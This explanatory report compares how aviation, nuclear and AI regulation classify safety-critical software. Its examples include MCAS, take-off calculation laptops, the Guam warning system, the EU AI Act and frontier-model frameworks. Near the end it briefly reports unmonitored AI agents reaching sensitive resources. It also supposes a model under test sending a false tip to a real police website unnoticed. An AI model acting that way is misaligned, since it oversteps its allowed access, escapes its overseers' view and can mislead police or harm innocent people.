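Boeing also rated an unintended activation as hazardous, a stricter rating, in a wider range of conditions that airliners seldom enter. To meet that rating's limit of one in 10 million hours, it multiplied the probability of the fault by a one-in-1,000 chance of being in those conditions. A fault could therefore occur once in 10,000 hours and still pass, so the stricter rating allowed more frequent faults than the milder one. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this approach was not standard.

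*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, notes that Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change and kept the rating. Investigators differ on whether those sessions included the full 2.5°. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the high-speed-only one. Boeing had reasoned that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new analysis because high speed was the critical case.

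The simulator tests also made the fault look simpler than it would be in flight. Boeing moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating anything that might cause MCAS to activate by mistake. The most likely cause was a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. A false reading would also set off several alarms, and the NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with them together. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but decided they were no worse than a single one because the crew would correct each in turn.

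### What the crews faced

On 28 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying to Jakarta read about 20° too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew, helped by another pilot travelling in the cockpit, took three minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. By then MCAS had activated 12 times.

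The captain reported some of the faults after landing, but not the shaking control column or the switches he had used. The manager on duty thought the problem was routine. The aircraft flew again the next morning with a different crew, and the same fault returned.

That captain pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, so he reacted as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But pulling back did not stop MCAS, which ran for ten seconds before he used the electric trim switches to reverse it. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain kept correcting it, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. Near the end, the first officer was pulling with 103 pounds of force, above the 75-pound limit in the design rules. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

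The FAA then ordered airlines to add instructions on this kind of fault to the flight manual. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off. The flight data suggest that the crew used the right switches, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim when they did, so they had to keep pulling back to hold the nose up. They apparently turned the electric motor back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

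The crews therefore saved one of the three flights with this fault. If an uncorrected fault destroys the aircraft, a major rating would require crews to save 9,999 of every 10,000 such flights. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but one success in three is very hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. The three-second figure went back at least to guidance on autopilots from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It was also meant for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. FAA studies of private pilots had found that some took minutes to recognise a malfunction and respond. A NASA study found that airline pilots also reacted much more slowly than the guidance assumed, even to events they expected.

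Boeing could fairly reply that it had followed the FAA's guidance and used the same assumptions for its other aircraft. Others made mistakes too. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, and the airline's mechanics did not record the test that should have revealed the error. But airlines and repair shops will always make some mistakes, and hazard ratings are meant to keep a single mistake from destroying an aircraft.

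### An old sensor with a new job

MCAS was certified as flight-control software, but its rating was too low, so it is an example of a stale classification rather than a misleading non-safety label. The sensor comes closer to role drift. Boeing carried it over unchanged from the previous 737, where a false reading could set off alarms and confuse the displays. On the MAX, a false reading could also cause MCAS to push the nose down.

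The certification rules made this easy to overlook. When a manufacturer modifies an approved design, it must reassess whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. The sensor was in neither group, because MCAS depended on it but did not change or affect it. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also assess "areas affecting a change", which would have included the sensor.

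The sensor's reliability was acceptable for the rating Boeing had chosen. Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, 737s had 25 stall warnings around take-off, mostly because of faulty sensors. That is about one in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times rarer than a major rating requires but a hundred times more frequent than a catastrophic rating allows. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out dependence on a single sensor. The MAX already had two, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

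Boeing had considered a worse combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. This combination was already catastrophic before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it missed that false readings from one sensor alone had become much more dangerous. Analyzing only the worst case can hide a milder, more frequent failure whose consequences have grown.

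The FAA was poorly placed to notice the problem. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents and never updated some of them to mention the low-speed extension. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the agency's behalf. The FAA initially kept responsibility for reviewing safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated it to Boeing. With hindsight, the Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

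The FAA (2021) put MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues in its review of the aircraft's return to service. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. With these changes, safety depends much less on how quickly a pilot works out what is happening.

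### New guidance on pilots' reactions

In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Among other things, it wanted manufacturers to consider every alarm that might accompany a fault and the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots. In a 2020 law on aircraft certification, Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document pilots' response times more clearly.

The FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), along with the guidance that contains the five categories. That guidance replaced a version from 1988. An advisory group had recommended changes in 2001, and in 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that manufacturers could still use "geriatric guidance".

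If a design relies on the crew to respond, manufacturers should now verify that pilots will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if pilots act late or not at all. The FAA adds that crew action should not replace proper design, and that manufacturers should update the hazard assessment as the design develops. If Boeing had followed this advice, it would have had to examine how pilots would respond to the more powerful MCAS with several alarms active.

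The guidance is voluntary, however, and manufacturers may propose other ways to comply with the rule. Those who follow it can still assume that the crew will handle a failure if it is recognisable and the workload is manageable. They may now need better evidence for this assumption, but the calculation still does not include a probability of crew error.

### Take-off figures from a laptop

Programs on electronic flight bags get much lighter scrutiny, even those that calculate take-off speeds and thrust. Regulators rate the effect of a failure as minor because they assume crew procedures will catch a wrong answer. Two accidents involving laptops show how heavily safety depends on that assumption.

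On 14 October 2004, an MK Airlines Boeing 747 freighter crashed while taking off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft weighed about 350 tonnes, but Canada's Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew had probably used speeds and thrust for about 240 tonnes, its weight on the previous take-off. The laptop program for calculating take-off speeds and thrust could cause this mistake by itself, because it could restore the old weight without a warning if a user entered the new weight and then looked at another page.

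The airline's procedures included an independent check of the take-off figures and a rough comparison to catch large errors. The investigators concluded that the crew had most likely skipped the independent check and had not done the comparison as required. Fatigue probably made mistakes more likely, since the crew had been on duty for a very long time. The airline also had no formal training programme for the laptop software.

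On 20 March 2009, an Emirates Airbus A340 with 275 people on board was preparing to leave Melbourne for Dubai when a pilot entered its weight into a laptop as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. During takeoff, the aircraft accelerated too slowly, scraped its tail on the runway, ran off the end and hit a light and an antenna before climbing away. The captain had applied full power just in time. The aircraft returned and landed without injuries.

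Emirates had several cross-checks to prevent this, but distractions interrupted them and none caught the missing 100 tonnes. Australia's investigators also found that the pilots had little sense of the right speeds, because they flew several types of Airbus at very different weights, and a speed that was badly wrong for this take-off would have been normal for another.

The laptop program at Melbourne gave the right answer for the weight entered, 262.9 tonnes. An assessment that considers only software malfunctions would therefore miss this accident. If the assessment covers wrong answers from any cause, the effect can be catastrophic, as it was at Halifax. A minor rating is reasonable only if crews almost always catch large errors.

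They may well do so. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and a review by the Australian investigators found only 31 accidents and incidents involving wrong take-off figures over about 20 years. But the review could include only cases that came to light. A crew that takes off with slightly wrong speeds on a long runway may never notice, as nearly happened in the TUI case.

The laptops also replaced paper tables, which pilots could misread. A ban on laptop calculations could therefore cause more errors than it prevented. Developing the software to level A would have made little difference at Melbourne, because testing software doesn't stop a pilot from typing a 2 instead of a 3. It might have helped at Halifax, but only if the developers had recognised that changing the weight without alerting the pilots was a hazard.

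Better independent checks could help more. Many airlines now have each pilot do the calculation on a separate device and compare the results. This check would probably have caught the typing error at Melbourne, but not the error at TUI, where both pilots would have started from the same wrong load sheet.

The Canadian investigators recommended a different kind of check, a system that measures the aircraft's acceleration during the take-off run and warns the crew if it is too low. Such a system could catch a wrong weight from any source because it does not rely on the figures the crew entered. Regulators doubted that the technology was ready and have not made it a general requirement. Airbus has since offered such a monitor on some of its aircraft.

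European regulators have tightened the rules for the laptops. Since 2019, commercial airlines in the EU have needed their national authority's approval to use the more important flight-bag applications, including those for take-off performance. To get approval, an airline must assess the risks, evaluate how people interact with the software, and set up procedures and training. The human check therefore gets more scrutiny, at least at the time of approval.

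### The warning that Guam's controllers did not get

Switching off a tool can also affect safety. On the night of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill about three miles short of the runway in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar computer had a program to warn controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low, so that they could alert the pilots. The program was running, but the FAA had set it to give no warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar, so it covered only a thin ring at the edge of the radar's range.

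The FAA had done this to stop frequent false alarms, because controllers who hear them all day may learn to ignore the genuine ones. But the change also removed the genuine warnings. FAA inspectors noticed the setting in 1995, two years before the crash, and nobody corrected it.

The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had failed to monitor him effectively. The NTSB also listed the FAA's decision to inhibit the warnings and its poor management of the system as a contributing factor. NTSB investigators calculated that a working system would have alerted the controller about a minute before impact.

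That minute might have been enough, but only if the controller noticed the alert and contacted the crew, and the pilots climbed at once. The program could not fly the aircraft or give orders to anyone, and a crew that flew the approach correctly would never have needed it. But it compared the aircraft's altitude with a stored map of the terrain, which made it an independent check on a tired crew.

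The absence of such a program mattered at Guam because the other defences had also failed. The runway's glide slope, a radio beam that guides pilots down at the right angle, was out of service that night. Someone who considers only the program's own failure might miss this risk and conclude that it has no safety effect, since the aircraft flies just as well without it. A change to an advisory tool's settings can therefore deserve as much scrutiny as a change to its code. After the crash, the FAA restored the warnings at Guam and checked the equivalent systems at other airports.

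### Sorting AI by how much it decides

EASA, the European regulator, sorts AI by how it shares work with people. At level 1, AI assists a person, for example by highlighting traffic on a display or suggesting a route. At level 2, a person and an AI system work as a team, and the system can make and carry out some decisions while the person supervises. At level 3, the system acts largely or entirely without supervision.

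In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, with comments open until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and systems based on machine learning. The level describes how work is divided between people and the system, and it doesn't replace the hazard category. A route adviser and an automatic pilot could both have hazardous failures, and their developers would have to address the severity of those failures as well as the level.

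This scheme classifies software by who makes the decision, which the older software levels do not do directly. But it relies on the division of work that the designers intend, so a route adviser would stay at level 1 even if dispatchers accepted every suggestion it made. In its earlier guidance, EASA asks developers to plan which data to record in service so that they can keep assessing safety. Records of which suggestions dispatchers reject could reveal a shift toward accepting them all.

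The FAA has no equivalent scale of authority, but its 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes *learned* AI, which developers train and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency wants to start with lower-risk uses and apply existing safety methods where it can. It also warns against treating AI like a person, because responsibility should stay with the people who design and operate it.

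The distinction between frozen models and models that keep learning is useful for certification. Regulators can test a frozen model once and know that the same model will be flying next year, while a model that keeps learning could become unsafe after approval. But a frozen model can still come to play a safety-critical role that its classification did not anticipate.

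## How do AI laws and developers' policies sort uses of general-purpose models?

AI laws and company policies sort models mainly by what their makers say they are for, what they can do, and how much computation it took to train them. All three tests can miss how much people have come to rely on a model.

Suppose the owner of a gas-fired power station uses a general-purpose model to rank maintenance requests by urgency. At first, planners read every request and treat the ranking as a suggestion. Two years later they read only the top 50 each week, so they don't see a report, ranked 180th, that a gas shut-off valve is sticking. Unless something else reveals the fault, the model now has a safety-critical role, although nobody has changed its code.

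### The EU's test of purpose

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places its most demanding requirements on *high-risk* systems. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent staff to oversee it. The Act requires providers to help these overseers stay aware of automation bias, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch.

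The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment. The antibiotic adviser described earlier would probably qualify, because a notified body must examine it. The second is that its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including policing, education and critical infrastructure. Annex III doesn't cover an unlisted use, even a dangerous one, until the Commission adds it.

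The Act defines *intended purpose* as the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service. At the power station, the developer's description therefore counts for more than how the planners usually use the system.

The European Commission is stricter than the FDA about human review. Its draft states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a listed use, because a person at the end of the process doesn't change what the system is for. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding a confirmation button.

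If a developer presents its general-purpose model as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Forbidding a use in the terms of service won't change this if the company's advertising promotes that use.

### What counts as a safety component

AI used in supplying electricity is on the list only if it is a *safety component*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of that term in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. Systems that only improve efficiency, convenience or performance don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

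The part about failure is the rule in this section closest to the idea of a safety-critical role. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, notes that this part can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. On a literal reading, it could cover the ranking model once the planners stopped reading the rest of the list.

The Commission reads the definition much more narrowly for infrastructure. Under its draft guidelines, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and "merely supportive, informational, organisational" tools don't qualify. Maintenance tools are harder to classify. The draft counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if failing to replace them could directly lead to harm. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports a similar example for regulated products.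 But the Commission also gives examples of maintenance tools that are not high-risk, and repeats them on its web page *Critical Infrastructure*.

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Commission's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spots heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | Helps prevent a collapse, although the bridge can operate without it |
| Finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes | Listed without a separate explanation |
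| Predicts road maintenance needs | No | One precaution among several, and the road system can operate without it |
| Predicts gas pipeline maintenance needs | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |
| Warns grid operators of a likely outage | No | Operators decide what to do, and a false warning causes no outage |

These reasons are hard to reconcile. The Commission takes a road's ability to operate without the software as evidence that the software isn't a safety component, but a bridge can also operate without its detector. Recital 55 of the Act, as reprinted by the consultancy DATUREX, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that are *not* necessary for it to function. A smoke alarm fits this description, since a building can function without one.

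In the outage example, the Commission considers what happens if the software raises a false alarm, but not what happens if it misses a real problem. Missed problems matter more once operators have stopped looking for trouble themselves. Operators then overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, which is the error of omission described in the experiments on automation bias.

The pipeline tool is exempt from the stricter rules because other safety systems don't depend on it. That reason is sensible at the time of the assessment, and the draft tells providers to take backups into account. But a pipeline company that trusts the tool may later inspect the pipe less often, and the reason would then no longer hold. At Three Mile Island, each of two valves was similarly exempt from stricter rules because the other one was there.

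One argument for reading the definition narrowly is that almost any tool in a power station, even the staff rota, could contribute to an accident through a long enough chain of events. If the law treated all these tools as high-risk, companies might keep using spreadsheets that make more mistakes instead. The EU changed the definition partly because it feared the old one would extend the high-risk label further than the risks justified.

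Two further conditions depend little on how dangerous a tool is. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system counts as high-risk infrastructure AI only if its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. The draft also excludes safety components used in nuclear energy production, because other laws cover nuclear power. Software that screens condition reports at a European nuclear plant would therefore probably not be on the list, even if it determined which pumps got repaired.

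### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) can exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing them, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

The Commission interprets these conditions strictly. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify as a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks the documents or labels some as less useful can't, because doing so affects the decision. Preparatory software can show an official the relevant laws, but it can't recommend an outcome for a particular case. By this logic, a tool that sorted maintenance requests by building might qualify, but one that ranked them by urgency would not.

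The Commission would also treat a system split into harmless-looking parts as a single system, for example if one model summarises requests and another ranks the summaries. This addresses one route to role drift described earlier, in which a second program treats the first one's advice as data, but only if the provider intends the parts to work together. A customer may connect two separate products on its own.

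Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, but they must write down their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration, but the Parliament and member states kept a simplified version, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Authorities can demand the written assessment and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

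If the ranking model's developer decides that it isn't a safety component, the model isn't on the list, so it doesn't need the exemption or the registration. The database would then include an exempted form-checker at a benefits office but not the software that ranks a power station's repairs.

### When a customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the power company bought a model for drafting emails and officially assigned it to detect dangerous wear in gas valves, the company would probably have to assess, document and test the new system as if it had developed it.

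The 2026 amendments also specify that the original provider must give the new one technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The power company could then have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

Article 25 is easier to apply to a customer that deliberately changes a model's purpose than to planners who gradually read fewer requests, going from 200 a week to 120 and then 50. Nobody gives the model a new purpose, and its official purpose is still to rank requests. If the instructions tell staff to read every request, a regulator might argue that the company has changed the conditions of use, which are part of the intended purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that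 might settle this.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The 2026 amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The main reason was that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready.

Systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cooley says a company may keep selling copies of the same model as long as the design stays materially the same. If the power station installs its ranking model in 2027, a major redesign in 2029 could bring it under the Act. If the station instead decides in 2029 to stop reading most of the requests, the model might stay outside the Act, because that decision changes the model's use, not its design.

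The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May, two months before the amended definition of a safety component. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Even the final version won't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which could give more weight to the words about failure and malfunction.

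### The American rule for federal agencies

The White House budget office's test depends more on how people actually use a system. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, told federal agencies to treat AI as *high-impact* when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, even with human oversight. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards.

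The user applies this test, so the same model can be high-impact in one office and not in another. An agency that noticed its staff relying more on a tool would also have reason to reclassify it. The rule doesn't cover private companies' own use of AI, though, so it would not apply to a privately owned power station. It could apply to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that runs Browns Ferry.

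Whether the ranking is covered depends largely on the word "principal". The ranking is one consideration among several while the planners read every request, but once they read only the top 50, it is the only reason nobody looks at the valve at number 180. An agency listing its decisions and the basis for each could easily leave this one out, because not looking at something hardly seems like a decision.

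### What developers' usage policies require

Developers also set conditions on use. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as medicine, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. Google's prohibited-use policy has a similar rule about automated decisions that harm people's rights in fields such as health care and employment.

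Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the model's output in fields such as health care and law, but only when that output goes to consumers. Its rules on critical infrastructure are mainly about sabotage. An engineer who uses Claude to rank repairs at work would probably not break either set of rules.

OpenAI's rule fits the power station better because it names critical infrastructure and requires review. But the station's operator could truthfully say that a planner reviews the list every week. A developer may be able to see the requests sent to its model and the ranking it returns, but not which requests the planners read. The developer can therefore require a reviewer in its usage policy without knowing how many of the model's misses that person catches.

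Usage policies can still do some good. Careful customers can learn from them what the developer considers unsafe, and the policies give the developer grounds to end a careless customer's access. Developers can also change them faster than legislators can change laws, which helps when people keep finding new uses for a model.

### Sorting by capability

The largest developers also test what a model could do before they release it, following Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies check whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or could automate a large part of AI research. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks also set thresholds for hacking, and DeepMind's has one for manipulating people on a large scale.

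A typical test of weapons knowledge compares how well people do on a dangerous task with and without the model's help. To test research ability, developers give the model long programming tasks or consider whether it could do a junior colleague's job. If the model reaches a threshold, the developer is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place, such as filters that block questions about weapons or better protection against theft of the model.

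Some of these tests have become too easy. When Anthropic assessed in February 2026 whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic argued from their answers that the model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers, and that the risk from automated research was very low.

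Sixteen colleagues may well know more about a model's weaknesses than a saturated test can show, but their answers concern what the model can replace, not what the company has come to depend on it for. A model that could never do a researcher's whole job might still be the only check on a certain kind of code.

Software can be dangerous to depend on without being very capable. Epic's first sepsis model was a single formula, and the TUI error involved a form of address in a booking system. Neither would have come close to a capability threshold, and the ranking model wouldn't either, at least for anything it does at the power station. If it were a powerful model with extra safeguards, those would stop it from explaining how to attack the station but wouldn't improve its ranking of valves.

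The frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, so it would be unfair to call this a flaw. But passing these tests does not show that a model is safe for every job. A hospital manager who reads that a model has completed its developer's safety evaluation could easily misunderstand what the evaluation covered.

Anthropic has started to report on more than model releases. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes two models in the company's August 2026 report that Anthropic doesn't expect to deploy widely outside the company. One is for internal use only, although it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. The report also covers an episode in which unmonitored AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had access to sensitive resources. Information about what a model can access comes closer to showing what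 depends on it, but developers publish far less of this information about their customers than about themselves.

### Sorting by training compute

Some laws use the amount of computation in training as a rough substitute for capability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which take more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, and requires its provider to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

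Such a threshold is appealing because developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, without arguing about what the model might do. It also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs on that scale.

But the number of training operations is a poor guide to capability, because training methods keep improving. If, for illustration, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both laws' thresholds.

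Whether a model falls below California's threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. The state counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major modifications. The EU also counts computation that developers use to generate artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^25 operations on the original run, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating data. The total is 9 × 10^25 without the data generation and 1.1 × 10^26 with it, so the method of counting could determine whether the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26. Both totals are far above the EU's threshold.

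The developer of a model below California's threshold may still have duties because of a larger model, and the EU can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds. One of those grounds is reach, which the AI Act presumes to be high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The number of business users gives some indication of how many organisations might depend on a model, but not of whether they are advertising agencies or hospitals.

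Whether the power station's ranking model falls above or below these thresholds makes no difference to the valve. A simple word-weighting program, like the one that did best at sorting nuclear condition reports, takes a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations. If the station used one of the largest models instead, the duties would fall on the model's developer. But California's law is about catastrophes such as weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and models that escape control, so it would give the developer no reason to ask how a customer ranks repairs.

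### When a test reaches a real website

Purpose, capability and compute are also poor guides to what can go wrong inside an AI company. For example, while a developer is testing a small model that it already sells, the model could send a false tip about an unsolved murder to a real police website without anyone at the company noticing for weeks.

A small model is unlikely to undergo the company's strictest capability tests, and it may fall below every compute threshold. The important facts here are that it could reach a live website and that nobody was monitoring what it did there.

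The police never chose to use the model, so no description of its purpose would mention them. The tip could still take up detectives' time, or point them towards an innocent person if someone believed it.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research. The Act does exclude research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, as well as systems that exist solely for scientific research.

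There are good reasons for the exemption. Developers need to find out how a model can go wrong before the public uses it, and they might test less if every alarming result could lead to a fine. Also, a company that finds a fault in its laboratory has not sold anyone a faulty product.

However, the Act's exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and a police website is part of the real world. A developer's lawyers could respond that the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data on whether it meets the Act's requirements. A laboratory test that reaches a real website by accident doesn't obviously fit that definition.

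Timing is a bigger difficulty for the developer in this example, because its model is already on sale and is hard to describe as one that hasn't yet reached the market. The exemption would also fit badly if the model sent the tip during everyday internal use, because an employee who gives a model an ordinary task isn't testing it. The exemption would fit best if an unreleased model misbehaved during an evaluation.

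Even without the exemption, the false tip might not break any specific duty. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A false tip that the police discard probably leads to none of these. If it led them to arrest an innocent person, that might count as a breach of fundamental rights law.

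## How could frontier AI deployments be gated by what depends on them?

A *deployment gate* is a condition that someone must meet before releasing an AI model or using it for a given purpose. AI developers' gates mostly test what a model can do. Engineers in aviation, car-making and nuclear power grade software tools by how much harm an error could cause and how likely people are to catch it. That approach could suit general-purpose models, provided organisations measure how many errors people catch instead of assuming they catch every one.

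### Tools for building aircraft and cars

Aviation engineers use many programs that never run on an aircraft, such as those that help them write or test flight software. DO-330, a companion to the DO-178C standard, explains how to *qualify* such a tool, or show that engineers can rely on it for a particular job. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a tool needs qualification if it replaces or reduces a step that DO-178C requires and nobody independently verifies its output. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer, usually doesn't need qualification because engineers test the finished software. A program that generates code from diagrams does need it if nobody checks the code against the diagrams.

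How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what its errors could do and how critical the aircraft software is. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lists five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A software | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
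| Put a fault into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss a fault, when the tool's results also justify dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault, with the other checks still in place | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The forum counts 76 objectives at TQL-1 and 14 at TQL-5, the level where most tools fall. The user of a TQL-5 tool can treat it as a black box, testing whether it works without needing evidence of how the developer built it.

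Suppose a manufacturer uses a TQL-5 program to look for a certain kind of mistake in level A software, then cites the program's clean results as a reason to skip some later tests. The program now needs to meet the stricter TQL-4, even though its code hasn't changed. *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains that DO-178C relies on several filters to catch errors, and that skipping tests for this reason in effect removes one. DO-178C therefore covers one way that software can drift into a more critical role.

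Copying the aircraft tool levels would understate the danger of AI screening. A tool that can only miss faults never needs a stricter level than TQL-4, presumably because other checks on the aircraft software remain. If a language model screens out an urgent repair before the people who plan repairs see it, there may be no later check.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, gives more weight to missed faults. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe how engineers list every use of every tool and ask whether a failure could put a dangerous fault into the vehicle or leave one undetected. If either could happen, they estimate how likely they are to prevent or detect the tool's error. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* grades this likelihood as high confidence, medium confidence or everything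 else. Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that a tool needs no formal qualification if it can't affect safety or if the existing process is highly likely to catch its errors.

Wildmoser and colleagues use the compression program Zip as an example. A team packs its finished software into a Zip archive for release, so a fault in Zip could corrupt a file that ends up in a car. If the team compares the unpacked files with the originals, it will almost certainly notice any corruption, so Zip needs no qualification. By the same logic, a team that stops comparing the files would have to put Zip in a stricter class, even if it still used the same version.

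A file comparison is dependable because a program does it the same way every time. When a person does the checking, "high confidence" may mean only that a procedure requires somebody to look. Under ISO 26262, engineers judge how well errors will be caught, but this judgement doesn't measure c, the share of a tool's misses that people catch.

itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists a record of successful use as one of four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262. For the most critical functions, the standard recommends other methods over this one. A record of use works better for a compiler, whose errors tend to show up in testing, than for a model that filters out material before people read it.

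### Tools for watching a reactor's equipment

Condition monitoring uses sensors and software to judge the health of equipment, and in nuclear plants it could replace some periodic tests. For example, the NRC is studying it as an alternative to quarterly tests of check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction. In February 2026 the agency published a report on how closely it should examine such software. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, lists its four factors:

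- the risk class of the equipment, from RISC-1 to RISC-4;
- whether the software describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one;
- the significance of a failure, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction;
- whether the technology is proven or novel.

Considering the equipment's risk class lets this approach account for context, because the same program can deserve close scrutiny on an emergency pump and almost none on an office heater. However, the list of functions may already be too short. At the same meeting, Giancarlo Lenci of the software company Metroscope presented a plan for software that would rank what maintenance staff should do next and trace the evidence from the sensor to the work order. Such software would recommend actions as well as predict faults.

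Lenci also wants plants to use proven diagnostics to update their risk assessments and remove "unwarranted conservatism". This could be reasonable if the diagnostics make failures less likely. But a plant that relaxed other precautions as a result would depend more on the software.

The fourth factor can also mislead, because staff tend to check a proven tool less. A gate that relaxed scrutiny of such tools would therefore need separate evidence that people still caught errors.

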